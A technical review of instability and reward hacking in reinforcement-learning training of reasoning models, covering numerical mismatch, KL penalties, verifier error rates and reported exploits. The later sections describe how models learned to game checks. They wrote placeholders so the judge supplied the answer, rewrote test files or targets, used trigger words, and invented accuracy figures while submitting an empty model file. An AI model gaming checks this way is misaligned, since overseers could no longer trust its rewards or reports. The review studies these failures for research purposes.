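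Most projects use one program to sample answers and another to train the model. Both load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently and round at different points. The common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so rounding a token's raw score of about 20 can shift it by up to 0.0625. The exponential function that converts scores into probabilities turns that shift into a difference of about 6%.

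Differences between the token probabilities computed by the training and sampling programs compound within an answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, divided each token's probability in the training program by its probability in the sampling program. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this ratio initially had a standard deviation of about 0.014. If the differences were independent across tokens, the two programs' probabilities for an 8,000-token answer would typically differ by a factor of 3.6.

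The differences can also grow from one update to the next. The training program computes each update as if the answers came from its own probabilities, so it gives some tokens too much weight and others too little. These errors can move the model toward outputs where the two programs disagree even more. Dong and colleagues found the widest disagreement among rare tokens, which makes those tokens the most vulnerable to these errors.

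Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones are used. Both Ring-Zero models are mixture-of-experts models.

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of handling the mismatch on their 104-billion-parameter model. The baseline calculated the probability ratio in the loss entirely from the sampling program's probabilities. The team's own correction takes the numerator from the training program:

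$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\theta}^{\text{training program}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\text{sampling program}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}
$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.012 in the sampling program and 0.010 in the training program. It appears 20% more often than the training program's probabilities imply. The corrected ratio is 0.010/0.012, or 0.83, which cancels the excess. The baseline's ratio starts at 1, so it doesn't correct for this.

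The baseline collapsed within about 800 steps. The gap between the programs grew sharply, entropy fell to zero and the reward fell sharply. IcePop, an existing method that adds thresholds to the ratio, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. With the team's own correction, the run stayed stable and the gap remained close to zero. IcePop would have looked like a solution in a 2,000-step test, so short experiments are a poor guide to whether a remedy will last.

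The Ring-Zero team also reduced the mismatch by using 32-bit arithmetic for the two most sensitive calculations, the attention weights and the final output layer, and reports that this removed sudden spikes in the loss. Fine-tuning the original base model on shortened answers also eliminated the mismatch that had built up during the first stage.

Researchers disagree about whether more precise arithmetic is enough. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) concludes that switching from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, virtually eliminates the mismatch. In the example above, FP16 would cut the largest rounding effect from about 6% to less than 1%.

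But in *Beyond Precision* (2026), training with FP16 collapsed much as it had with BF16. A schedule that lowers the learning rate, triggered by answer length, kept training stable. Both results are plausible, since FP16's rounding errors start smaller but training can still amplify them.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

According to *Scaling Up RL*, DAPO and other projects dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long reasoning naturally moves away from its starting point. NVIDIA argues that this mostly applies to base models. A distilled model already writes coherent reasoning, so keeping it close to its starting point makes training more stable and preserves entropy.

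Hu and colleagues tested the penalty on the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, both as a term in the loss and as a deduction from the reward. Training without either version gave the best benchmark scores and the most growth in answer length. They also preferred to leave the penalty out when training a Llama model that they had first fine-tuned on reasoning examples. This preference counts against NVIDIA's distinction, as does *JustRL*.

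Ring-Zero did the reverse of what NVIDIA's distinction suggests. In the first stage, which started from a base model, training without the penalty caused the gap between the sampling and training programs to grow without limit, entropy to collapse and the reward to crash. In the second stage, which started from a fine-tuned model, Tang and colleagues removed the penalty because they expected it to restrict exploration, and training remained stable.

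| Training run | Starting model | Updates per rollout step | KL coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | base | 1 | 0 | – |
| DAPO | base | 16 | 0 | – |
| JustRL | distilled | 4 | 0 | – |
| NVIDIA | distilled | 4 | 0.0001 | replaced when progress stalled or scores fell |
| Ring-Zero, first stage | base, mixture of experts | 16, later 8 | 0.0001 | replaced every 400 steps |
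| Ring-Zero, second stage | fine-tuned, mixture of experts | 16 or 8 | 0 | – |

The size of the numerical mismatch explains these choices better than whether the model could already reason. Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and JustRL trained dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Ring-Zero's first stage combined a mixture-of-experts model with an algorithm that strongly amplifies rare tokens. Self-distillation had greatly reduced the mismatch by the second stage.

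The KL penalty probably helps by slowing the model's movement toward outputs where the gap between the two programs is large, though it does not measure that gap. Removing either the penalty or the corrected ratio led to collapse, so neither was enough alone if Tang and colleagues kept the rest of their final recipe in each test.

The case for the penalty is weaker for NVIDIA's model. The penalty raised entropy in a short comparison, but so did DAPO's wider clipping range, which *JustRL* used for more than 4,000 steps without a penalty. The penalty might still be useful for training on several domains at once, which *JustRL* did not attempt.

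### Whether "objective-level hacking" is hacking

Dong and colleagues offer a general explanation for why the mismatch grows. They call it objective-level hacking and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed verifier. In their account, the verifier works correctly, but the loss gives individual tokens the wrong weights. This adds an unintended term to the objective, and the model learns to increase that term.

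For the numerical mismatch, they derive this term explicitly. Let $X_{i,t}$ be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective, leaving out clipping. The program samples the token too often or too rarely by a factor of $\pi_{\text{sampling}}/\pi_{\text{training}}$, which averages 1 over the training program's probabilities. The difference between the actual objective $\mathcal{J}'$ and the intended one $\mathcal{J}$ is therefore approximately a sum of covariances:

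$$
\mathcal{J}'-\mathcal{J}\approx\sum_{i,t}\mathrm{Cov}\Big(X_{i,t},\ \frac{\pi_{\text{sampling}}}{\pi_{\text{training}}}\Big)
$$

Dong and colleagues argue that this term widens the gap by encouraging the model to use tokens that appear in good answers and that the sampling program makes too likely. They tested the wider theory on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by changing the token weights in several ways. Most tests used GSPO, which clips whole answers and showed no abnormal growth in the mismatch.

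| Algorithm | Change to the token weights | Mismatch between the programs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | corrected for the initial mismatch | grew more slowly |
| GRPO | upper clipping range narrowed from 0.28 to 0.24 and 0.2 | grew faster |
| GSPO | none | no abnormal growth |
| GSPO | rare tokens counted 1.2, 2 or 3 times | grew, and faster with larger weights |
| GSPO | rare tokens ignored | grew |
| GSPO | random weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 | no abnormal growth |

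The strongest evidence comes from comparing systematic and random changes to token weights. Giving rare tokens (those with a probability below 0.1) just 20% more weight made the mismatch grow, while random changes of similar size were harmless. A consistent bias can build up over many updates, whereas random errors mostly cancel.

GSPO initially clipped about 15% of tokens and GRPO only about 0.2%, so the number of clipped tokens does not explain the results. GRPO clips tokens based on how much each one's probability has changed, which distorts the tokens' relative weights within an answer.

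In Ring-Zero, DAPO and CISPO dropped fewer rare tokens than GRPO but were less stable, which is hard to reconcile with the clipping result. However, the algorithms differed in more than clipping, and Tang and colleagues ranked them by overall stability rather than by how fast the mismatch grew.

The mismatch explanation also matters less for dense models. Over the same number of updates, the mismatch grew by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model but by only 2% in a dense 7-billion-parameter model. The two models were trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent the mixture-of-experts model from collapsing. NVIDIA's resets, which worked on a small dense model, might therefore not work on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

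"Hacking" is a misleading name for what these experiments found. Within each update, the ratio between the two programs is a constant calculated from the old parameters. It changes each token's weight in the loss, but no gradient directly favours a wider gap. The mismatch also grew both when rare tokens were given double weight and when they were given zero weight. If the model were learning to exploit the gap, these opposite changes would be unlikely to have the same effect.

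Dong and colleagues report that an approximation of the unintended term rose when rare tokens counted double, which they offer as evidence that training optimizes the term. The rise is unsurprising, because the altered loss explicitly includes that term. The result does not show that a wider mismatch makes the term larger.

The collapse also lowers the model's performance. The biased token weights are better described as an objective artifact, and the growing mismatch and eventual collapse as an optimization failure. A stricter verifier would not prevent either one, because neither was caused by the verifier's scores.

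## Whether the models learned to cheat the answer checkers

Several open recipes rest on the assumption that rule-based checkers are safe from the cheating that spoils learned reward models. *DAPO* gives this as its reason for scoring final answers by rule, as DeepSeek had done, and Hu and colleagues made a similar argument for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The assumption mostly holds for mathematics problems with short numerical answers. Checkers make many mistakes on these problems, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, which earns the model no reward. The assumption fails when a rule tests only part of the task, when the model can edit the test, or when another model judges the answers.

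### How a math verifier reads an answer

A math verifier extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the reference answer. Some verifiers compare the two character by character. Others also test whether two numbers agree within a tolerance, or use an algebra program to check whether two expressions are equal. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts.

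*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four verifiers on 4,990 reference answers, rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest rates came from two settings of the same open library, Math-Verify, and those settings disagreed on half of the cases. Most of the library's errors involved whitespace and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject it when followed by a period. The rates are not fully comparable, because Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. Real models also do not produce all these variants equally often.

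Tests on real model outputs also found mostly false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on answers from a distilled 32-billion-parameter model. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to parse. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses rejected in the *TinyV* project were correct.

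False positives are rarer but can be systematic. One of Xin's verifiers allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A model would gain little from exploiting this, since getting within 0.01% of a large number usually requires solving most of the problem.

### How the open projects reduced verifier errors

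DAPO avoided most parsing problems by using a language model to rewrite the questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, the new question asks for $a+b+c$, so $(3+\sqrt5)/2$ becomes 10. The rewritten question has to specify the form of the expression, because $(6+\sqrt{20})/4$ is the same number and would give 30. The change lets a few wrong answers through, since a model that arrives at $(2+\sqrt7)/1$ would also answer 10.

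NVIDIA's prolonged training accepted an answer if either of two verifiers passed it. If each verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and their errors are independent, the pair rejects about 2%. The improvement is much smaller if the same notation causes both to fail. The rule also lets through any wrong answer that either verifier accepts, so it is worthwhile only if both almost never accept one.

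He and colleagues compared five verifiers before training the Skywork-OR1 models. One lost exponents while parsing, and another sometimes stalled. Two more, including DeepScaleR's, had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. The team chose Math-Verify and added its own steps. The resulting program reads the answer that follows the reasoning, accepts it if the parsed text matches the reference exactly, and otherwise runs Math-Verify's equivalence test. The team found it crucial to put the reference answer in a box before parsing, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

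The Skywork team also found invalid questions in its data, such as one that asked only which number is greater than 0.7. Some had passed the difficulty filter because the model had given the expected answer at least once in 16 attempts. The team suggests that the model had seen similar questions or that the answers were easy to guess. The verifier worked as intended, but it rewarded answers that the model could not have reached by reasoning. Two language models then voted on the quality of each question, and the team removed between 1,000 and 2,000 questions.

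### What verifier errors do to training

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. For an answer whose true score $r^*$ is 1 or 0, the expected reward is

$$
\mathbb{E}[R]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*
$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any constant added to every answer's expected reward, so random checker errors only narrow the gap between correct and wrong answers. With 14% false negatives and 1% false positives, the gap shrinks to 85% of its original size. Training should still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

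Experiments partly confirm this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which should reduce the gap to a fifth of its original size. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, which the formula does not predict.

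Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and OLMo models to add and subtract decimal numbers, building a known error into the verifier each time.

| Error built into the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker | slower learning, similar final level |
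| Accepted wrong answers close to the right number | levelled off early |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | levelled off early |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | collapsed almost to zero |

With the second error, nearly all wrong answers earned a reward by about step 50. The rewards in each group were then almost identical, so training stalled. The two trigger words had different effects because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, whereas with "python" as the trigger, the model wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

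Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The overall error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. Training can only reinforce what the model samples, so a loophole that never appears in its samples does no harm.

These verifiers had artificial errors, but models can also exploit a verifier that works exactly as written. In an inductive-logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi discuss, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the verifier tested only whether they had labelled the given examples correctly. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, this reward began to diverge from true success at about step 250.

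### Gains from random rewards on Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though such rewards carry no information about correctness. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

This can't be cheating, since no behaviour earns more than any other. Researchers have proposed other explanations:

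- Clipping may strengthen habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- Qwen may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%.
- Stronger models may benefit more in general, since more of the answers that receive a reward by luck are correct.

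*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes a study that found random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes hurt, and that attributed the reported gains to evaluation artifacts. Answer format is one plausible artifact, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained so much from a format reward alone.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests the third explanation by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Trained on one set of answers, the first checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the second gained 4.5. Trained on another set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The quality of the answers cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints, because both learned from the same ones. The result also shows that such gains are not unique to Qwen.

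Rewarding consistently wrong answers does more harm than these results might suggest. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was accurate, especially for a Qwen model.

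### When another model does the checking

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that a rule misses. Huang and colleagues had one check only the answers that the rules had rejected. With a small distilled model as this second checker, Qwen2.5-7B reached a benchmark average of 57.3, compared with 55.0 with rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check, and much less for the numerical answers common in competitions.

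Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Its recall on the answers that the rules had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved. But the model being trained learned to fool the verifier, and the benchmark average peaked at only 55.6. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward began to diverge from the judgments of GPT-4o, which served as the reference, near step 450. The design accepts an answer if either checker passes it, as NVIDIA's rule does. This is safe when both checkers are strict programs, but when one is a model, every pattern that fools it earns the full reward.

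The patterns can be as simple as empty characters or garbled text, which often passed as correct answers in tests of verifiers that write out their reasoning. Verifiers that output only a verdict accepted these much less often. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another project, 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Retraining that judge on known exploits prevented such collapses, but a new search still found phrases that fooled it.

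### The placeholder that made the judge do the work

In *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), the judge itself supplied the missing answer. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose ideas for research questions taken from published papers. The judge compared each idea with the source paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the method matched and 0 otherwise.

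The model learned to write only a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...". The judge was given the question and the abstract, so it filled in the placeholder itself. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a close match and rewarded the model. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by epoch 11. On a reward curve, this looks like successful learning. The team found the exploit by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1.

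The model could have learned this exploit without planning it, although Salimi and colleagues describe the placeholder as intentional. The published prompt has a bracketed placeholder where the answer belongs, so the first outputs containing it may have been failed attempts to fill in the template. When almost every other answer scores 0, an output that succeeds once by accident gets a large advantage and quickly becomes more common.

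The team replaced the judge with two analyst models that debate the match and a third that decides. They tested the old and new designs on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. Precision, the share of accepted ideas that actually matched, rose from 0.85 to 1.00. Recall, the share of matching ideas that were accepted, fell from 0.49 to 0.30. The team preferred the new design because rewarding bad ideas leads to exploits, while missing good ones mainly slows learning.

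The new judge's perfect precision is based on only about 17 accepted ideas per test, a number inferred from the reported recall and accuracy. With so few cases, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 16%. The test ideas also came from earlier training runs, so they could not include exploits that a model might discover against the new judge.

Among the large open runs, Ring-Zero also switched to a model judge. Tang and colleagues trained on easily checked problems first and much harder ones later, when they replaced the correctness rule with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. This model uses the reference answer to judge each response correct or incorrect. A strict format rule would deny the format reward to an empty output, but it does not restrict what the model writes between the answer tags. Ring-Zero's later rewards therefore lack the protection against cheating that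 rule-based checking is supposed to provide.

### Weak tests and Countdown-Code

In programming tasks, an incorrect program can pass the verifier's tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks whose original tests accept many programs that stricter tests reject. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Incorrect programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model did not learn to get more undeserved rewards.

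The result can be very different when a model can change the test itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to measure this. The model receives one file with a Countdown arithmetic puzzle and another with the code that checks the solution. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or target, or rewrite the check so that it always passes. The model is rewarded in training for passing the check, with a small additional reward for format. A separate program tests the solution against the original puzzle, so the team can count every case of cheating.

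Of eight instruction-tuned models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. In the final test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to one it could reach.

The team then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that passed the check, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning and were above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check, so it seems to have learned a particular method from the examples as well as a general tendency to cheat.

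Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples among 2,000 solutions from 5% to 20%. Cheating generally started earlier when the share was higher. They conclude that the share matters, not the size of the dataset. But because the total was fixed, a higher share also meant more cheating examples, so either the share or the number could explain the result.

The fine-tuning result matters for projects such as Skywork and NVIDIA's, which started from distilled models. Keeping only solutions that earn the reward does not remove bad habits that also earn it. However, a model has no test file to edit in a run that uses only mathematics problems, so an inherited habit of editing tests would have no use there.

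Results from a tool-use benchmark suggest that zero RL may make a model more likely to take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to skip work or tamper with the evaluation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of runs, the highest rate of any model, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. In one run, R1-Zero read the submission checker, invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The two models share pretraining but differ in all later training, so Thaman treats the comparison as observational. The benchmark results also do not show that R1-Zero cheated its verifiers during training.

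### Longer answers under a learned reward

Open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation have no reference answer, so zero RL on them needs a reward model. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics, science and general conversation together. A model based on Qwen2.5-72B rated the conversational answers from −5 to 5. These answers kept getting longer during training, without a matching increase in substantive reasoning.

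The paper attributes this to the known preference of reward models for long answers. If this is right, the lengthening is a reward exploit, unlike most of the lengthening in the mathematics runs, where a correct answer earns the same reward at any length.

They added two penalties to address this. The first applies to an answer more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it and reaches its maximum at 2,048 tokens. The second applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens. Length then grew more steadily. However, a model can reduce the first penalty by padding its reasoning instead of shortening its answer.

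### Majority votes in place of true answers

Some projects try to train without reference answers. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, giving 12 seven times, 15 five times, and four other answers once each. If the correct answer is 15, each answer of 12 gets an advantage of +1.13, and each answer of 15 gets −0.88. Training therefore makes the error more common, and once all 16 answers agree, the advantages are zero, so this reward can't correct it.

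Rewarding answers that match the most common one can still work well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because wrong answers often differ from one another. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and the most common one appears three times, the other 13 still correctly get no reward. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2.

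In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on the model's own confidence. With longer training on larger datasets, performance rose and then fell under every method. They show that all these rewards reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. The timing of the decline depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi summarize, the accuracy of the rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

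This is the simplest form of reward exploit, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full reward even if the answer is wrong. The outputs become uniform, as they do in entropy collapse, but here the reward directly favours uniformity. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately.

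### Why few open math runs report cheating

Few of the open mathematics projects report that a model cheated its verifier, partly because of the task itself. When the answer is a whole number and a program compares it with the reference, the model has no judge to persuade and no test to edit. Khalifa and colleagues built their environment partly because ordinary mathematics training has so little to exploit. The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this view, because the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgments with the fine-tuned verifier but not with rules alone.

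But few authors looked for cheating. Most published error rates were measured on a fixed set of answers, as in the checks the Skywork team ran before training. If a model learns to trigger an error, that error becomes more common, so the rate has to be measured again on the model's own outputs during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a more reliable reward alongside the one used in training. Reading a sample of rewarded answers takes less effort, and it was enough to expose the placeholder exploit.

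Benchmark scores might not reveal the problem. If a project evaluates its model with the same verifier it used in training, an exploit raises both the training reward and the benchmark score. Even an accurate verifier checks only the final answer. If a model can guess the answer to a question 2% of the time, about 28% of groups of 16 sampled answers will contain at least one lucky guess. Training then reinforces the reasoning that came before the guess, however poor it was.

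## When in training each problem appeared

Most of the open reports date a problem by training step, if they date it at all. Step numbers aren't directly comparable across projects, because one project's step can contain fifty times as many answers as another's.

### Why step counts do not compare

A step count alone doesn't show how many answers were sampled or how many gradient updates were made. The number of answers sampled determines how many chances the model has had to happen to produce a new behaviour. The number of updates, together with the learning rate, limits how much training can have changed the model.

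Two newer papers in the table deal with timing directly. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured when models learn to exploit flawed programming tests. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long training stays stable under recipes for programming agents.

| Run | Answers per rollout step | Updates per rollout step | Answers per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 8,192 | 16 | 512 |
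| NVIDIA, initial settings | 4,096 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, first stage | 4,096 | 2 | 2,048 |
| Skywork's baseline for tests | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| SimHack, default settings | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| Arctic-SWE, 160-task test | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The Skywork team (He et al.) reports that the accuracy of finished answers fell over the first 100 steps of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which included 409,600 answers and 200 updates. DAPO takes 50 rollout steps to sample that many answers, but fewer than 13 to make 200 updates. In another run, with a low sampling temperature, the Skywork team saw entropy fall close to zero within about 100 steps. That run used a quarter as many questions per step, so its 100 steps included 102,400 answers but still 200 updates.

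The lengths of whole runs change just as much when measured in answers instead of steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps were updates, equivalent to 650 rollout steps and 5.3 million answers. ScaleRL's 7,400 steps produced about 5.7 million answers at its standard batch size. NVIDIA's 3,000 steps produced about 12.3 million at the initial settings, so the run with the fewest reported steps sampled the most answers.

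Even these totals can be too low, because they leave out the groups that dynamic sampling discards. *BroRL* lists about 14.1 million answers for 134 steps, or 105,000 per step, although a full batch holds only 65,536. The discarded groups probably account for the difference. The main training curve in *DAPO* is plotted against updates rather than rollout steps, so 4,800 on its axis means 300 rollout steps.

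### The reported onsets

An asterisk marks an onset reported without a step number. Many of these problems are shown only as curves, and for those the table gives whatever position in training the text mentions. "No report" means the paper does not discuss whether the problem returned.

| Problem | Run and model size | Onset | First sign | Fix | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse with several updates per batch | Skywork test, 7B | within a few steps | entropy | one update per batch | slower decline remained |
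| Entropy collapse at temperature 0.6 | Skywork test, 32B | at the start or within about 100 steps | entropy | temperature of 1.0 | entropy still fell later |
| Less accurate finished answers | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | first 100 steps | accuracy of finished answers | none | began to recover unaided |
| Loss of all gains on another dataset | Skywork test, 32B | after 300 steps | AIME 2024 score | stricter choice of data | no report |
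| Model pulled back to its reference | Skywork test, 7B | second stage* | KL divergence | no KL penalty | no report |
| Entropy explosion under a fixed bonus | Skywork test, 7B | not stated* | entropy | adaptive bonus | unstable with four updates per batch |
| Entropy collapse | DAPO, 32B | early* | entropy | wider upper clipping range | no |
| Long, degenerate answers | DAPO, 32B | not stated* | entropy and length | token-level loss | no report |
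| Noise from truncated answers | DAPO, 32B | not stated* | AIME 2024 score and entropy | filter, gradual penalty | no report |
| Longer wrong answers | Dr. GRPO comparison, 1.5B | when reward gains slowed* | answer length | no division by length | no |
| Instability at temperature 0.6 | NVIDIA test, 1.5B | early in Run 1* | reward and AIME 2024 score | temperature of 1.2 | no report |
| Falling validation scores | NVIDIA, 1.5B | end of Run 1* | Codeforces score | hard reset | the team needed further resets |
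| Answers that did not stop | NVIDIA, 1.5B | Run 3, after new data* | answer length | penalty for not stopping | no report |
| Plateau | NVIDIA, 1.5B | about 3,000 steps | mathematics score | 512 answers per question | not within 191 steps |
| Garbled text after the answer | Ring-Zero test, 104B | not stated* | length rising, reward flat | strict format rule | no |
| Collapse from numerical mismatch | Ring-Zero test, 104B | within about 800 steps | gap between programs | IcePop | yes, near step 2,700 |
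| Collapse despite IcePop | Ring-Zero test, 104B | near step 2,700 | gap between programs | corrected ratio | no |
| Collapse without a KL penalty | Ring-Zero test, 104B | not stated* | gap between programs | KL penalty | no |
| Longer answers to easy questions | Ring-Zero | gradual* | length on solved questions | self-distillation, sample-level loss | no report |
| Collapse under rewards for brevity | Lee and colleagues, 1.7B | between steps 400 and 1,200* | answer length | a bonus that weakens when accuracy drops | not in one run |
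| Instability with many truncated answers | ScaleRL's baseline, 8B | about 3,500 GPU-hours | truncation rate | ScaleRL recipe | no |
| Checker model fooled | Huang and colleagues, 7B | near step 450 | disagreement with GPT-4o | rules alone avoided it | – |
| Placeholder answers | Salimi and colleagues, 14B | after about 6 epochs | sudden rise in reward | three-model judge | no report |
| Collapse of a public recipe | Arctic-SWE, 4B | by epoch 11 (55 updates) | reward | stricter reward | yes, from epoch 42 |
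| Collapse under the stricter reward | Arctic-SWE, 4B | epoch 42 (210 updates) | reward and format | check of the raw output | no |
| Forgetting of mastered tasks | Arctic-SWE, 4B | after step 250 | validation score | none | not seen in a 9B model |

### Early, late and triggered problems

Entropy collapse is the first problem to appear in almost every project that reports it, probably because it doesn't require the model to learn any new behaviour. Problems caused by a low sampling temperature or a low length limit also appear within the first few hundred steps.

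In most of the experiments that report when reward exploits appeared, they appeared slightly later, at about 170 to 450 steps. Unlike entropy collapse, an exploit can't start until the model happens to produce it.

Only a few problems were reported at a specific step after step 1,000. One was the Ring-Zero collapse near step 2,700, an early failure that IcePop had delayed. NVIDIA's plateau was reported at 3,000 steps but may have begun earlier, because scores can flatten gradually. The decline at the end of NVIDIA's first run may also have come after step 1,000, but the length of that run appears only in a graph.

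Elapsed training may not fully explain even the late collapse. Tang and colleagues doubled the length limit every 800 steps in their main run. If the tests on the smaller model followed the same schedule, IcePop failed about 300 steps after the limit rose to 32,000 tokens. The team says that extreme length increases the mismatch between the two programs, so a run with a fixed limit might have lasted longer.

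Other problems clearly followed a change to the training data. NVIDIA's model stopped ending its answers some time after the team added instruction-following tasks. When He and colleagues tried the DeepScaleR training data on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose slightly, fell sharply after 300 steps and eventually returned to its starting level. The same data had worked well for smaller models, so whether a dataset works can depend on model size.

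The Skywork team also found that the KL penalty caused a problem only in the second stage of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a coefficient of 0.001, then continued at a 16K length limit with and without the penalty. With it, the model moved rapidly back toward the original distilled model, and its AIME 2024 score hardly improved. The higher limit may have triggered this by removing the pressure that had kept answers shorter than the reference model's. The result does not contradict *Scaling Up RL*, which used a coefficient ten times smaller and periodically replaced the reference model.

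Training reward was rarely the first sign of trouble. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, so the team watched answer length and validation accuracy together. Length alone can mislead because it also stagnated or fell for long periods in healthy runs.

### Measuring when an exploit takes over

Phrases such as "early in training" leave open how widespread a problem had become. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward:

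$$
t_{50}=\min\{t: H_t\ge 0.5\}
$$

Here $H_t$ is the share of answers at step $t$ that use the exploit. The definition is precise, but it gives a late starting point, since a team reading samples could notice an exploit long before it appears in half of them.

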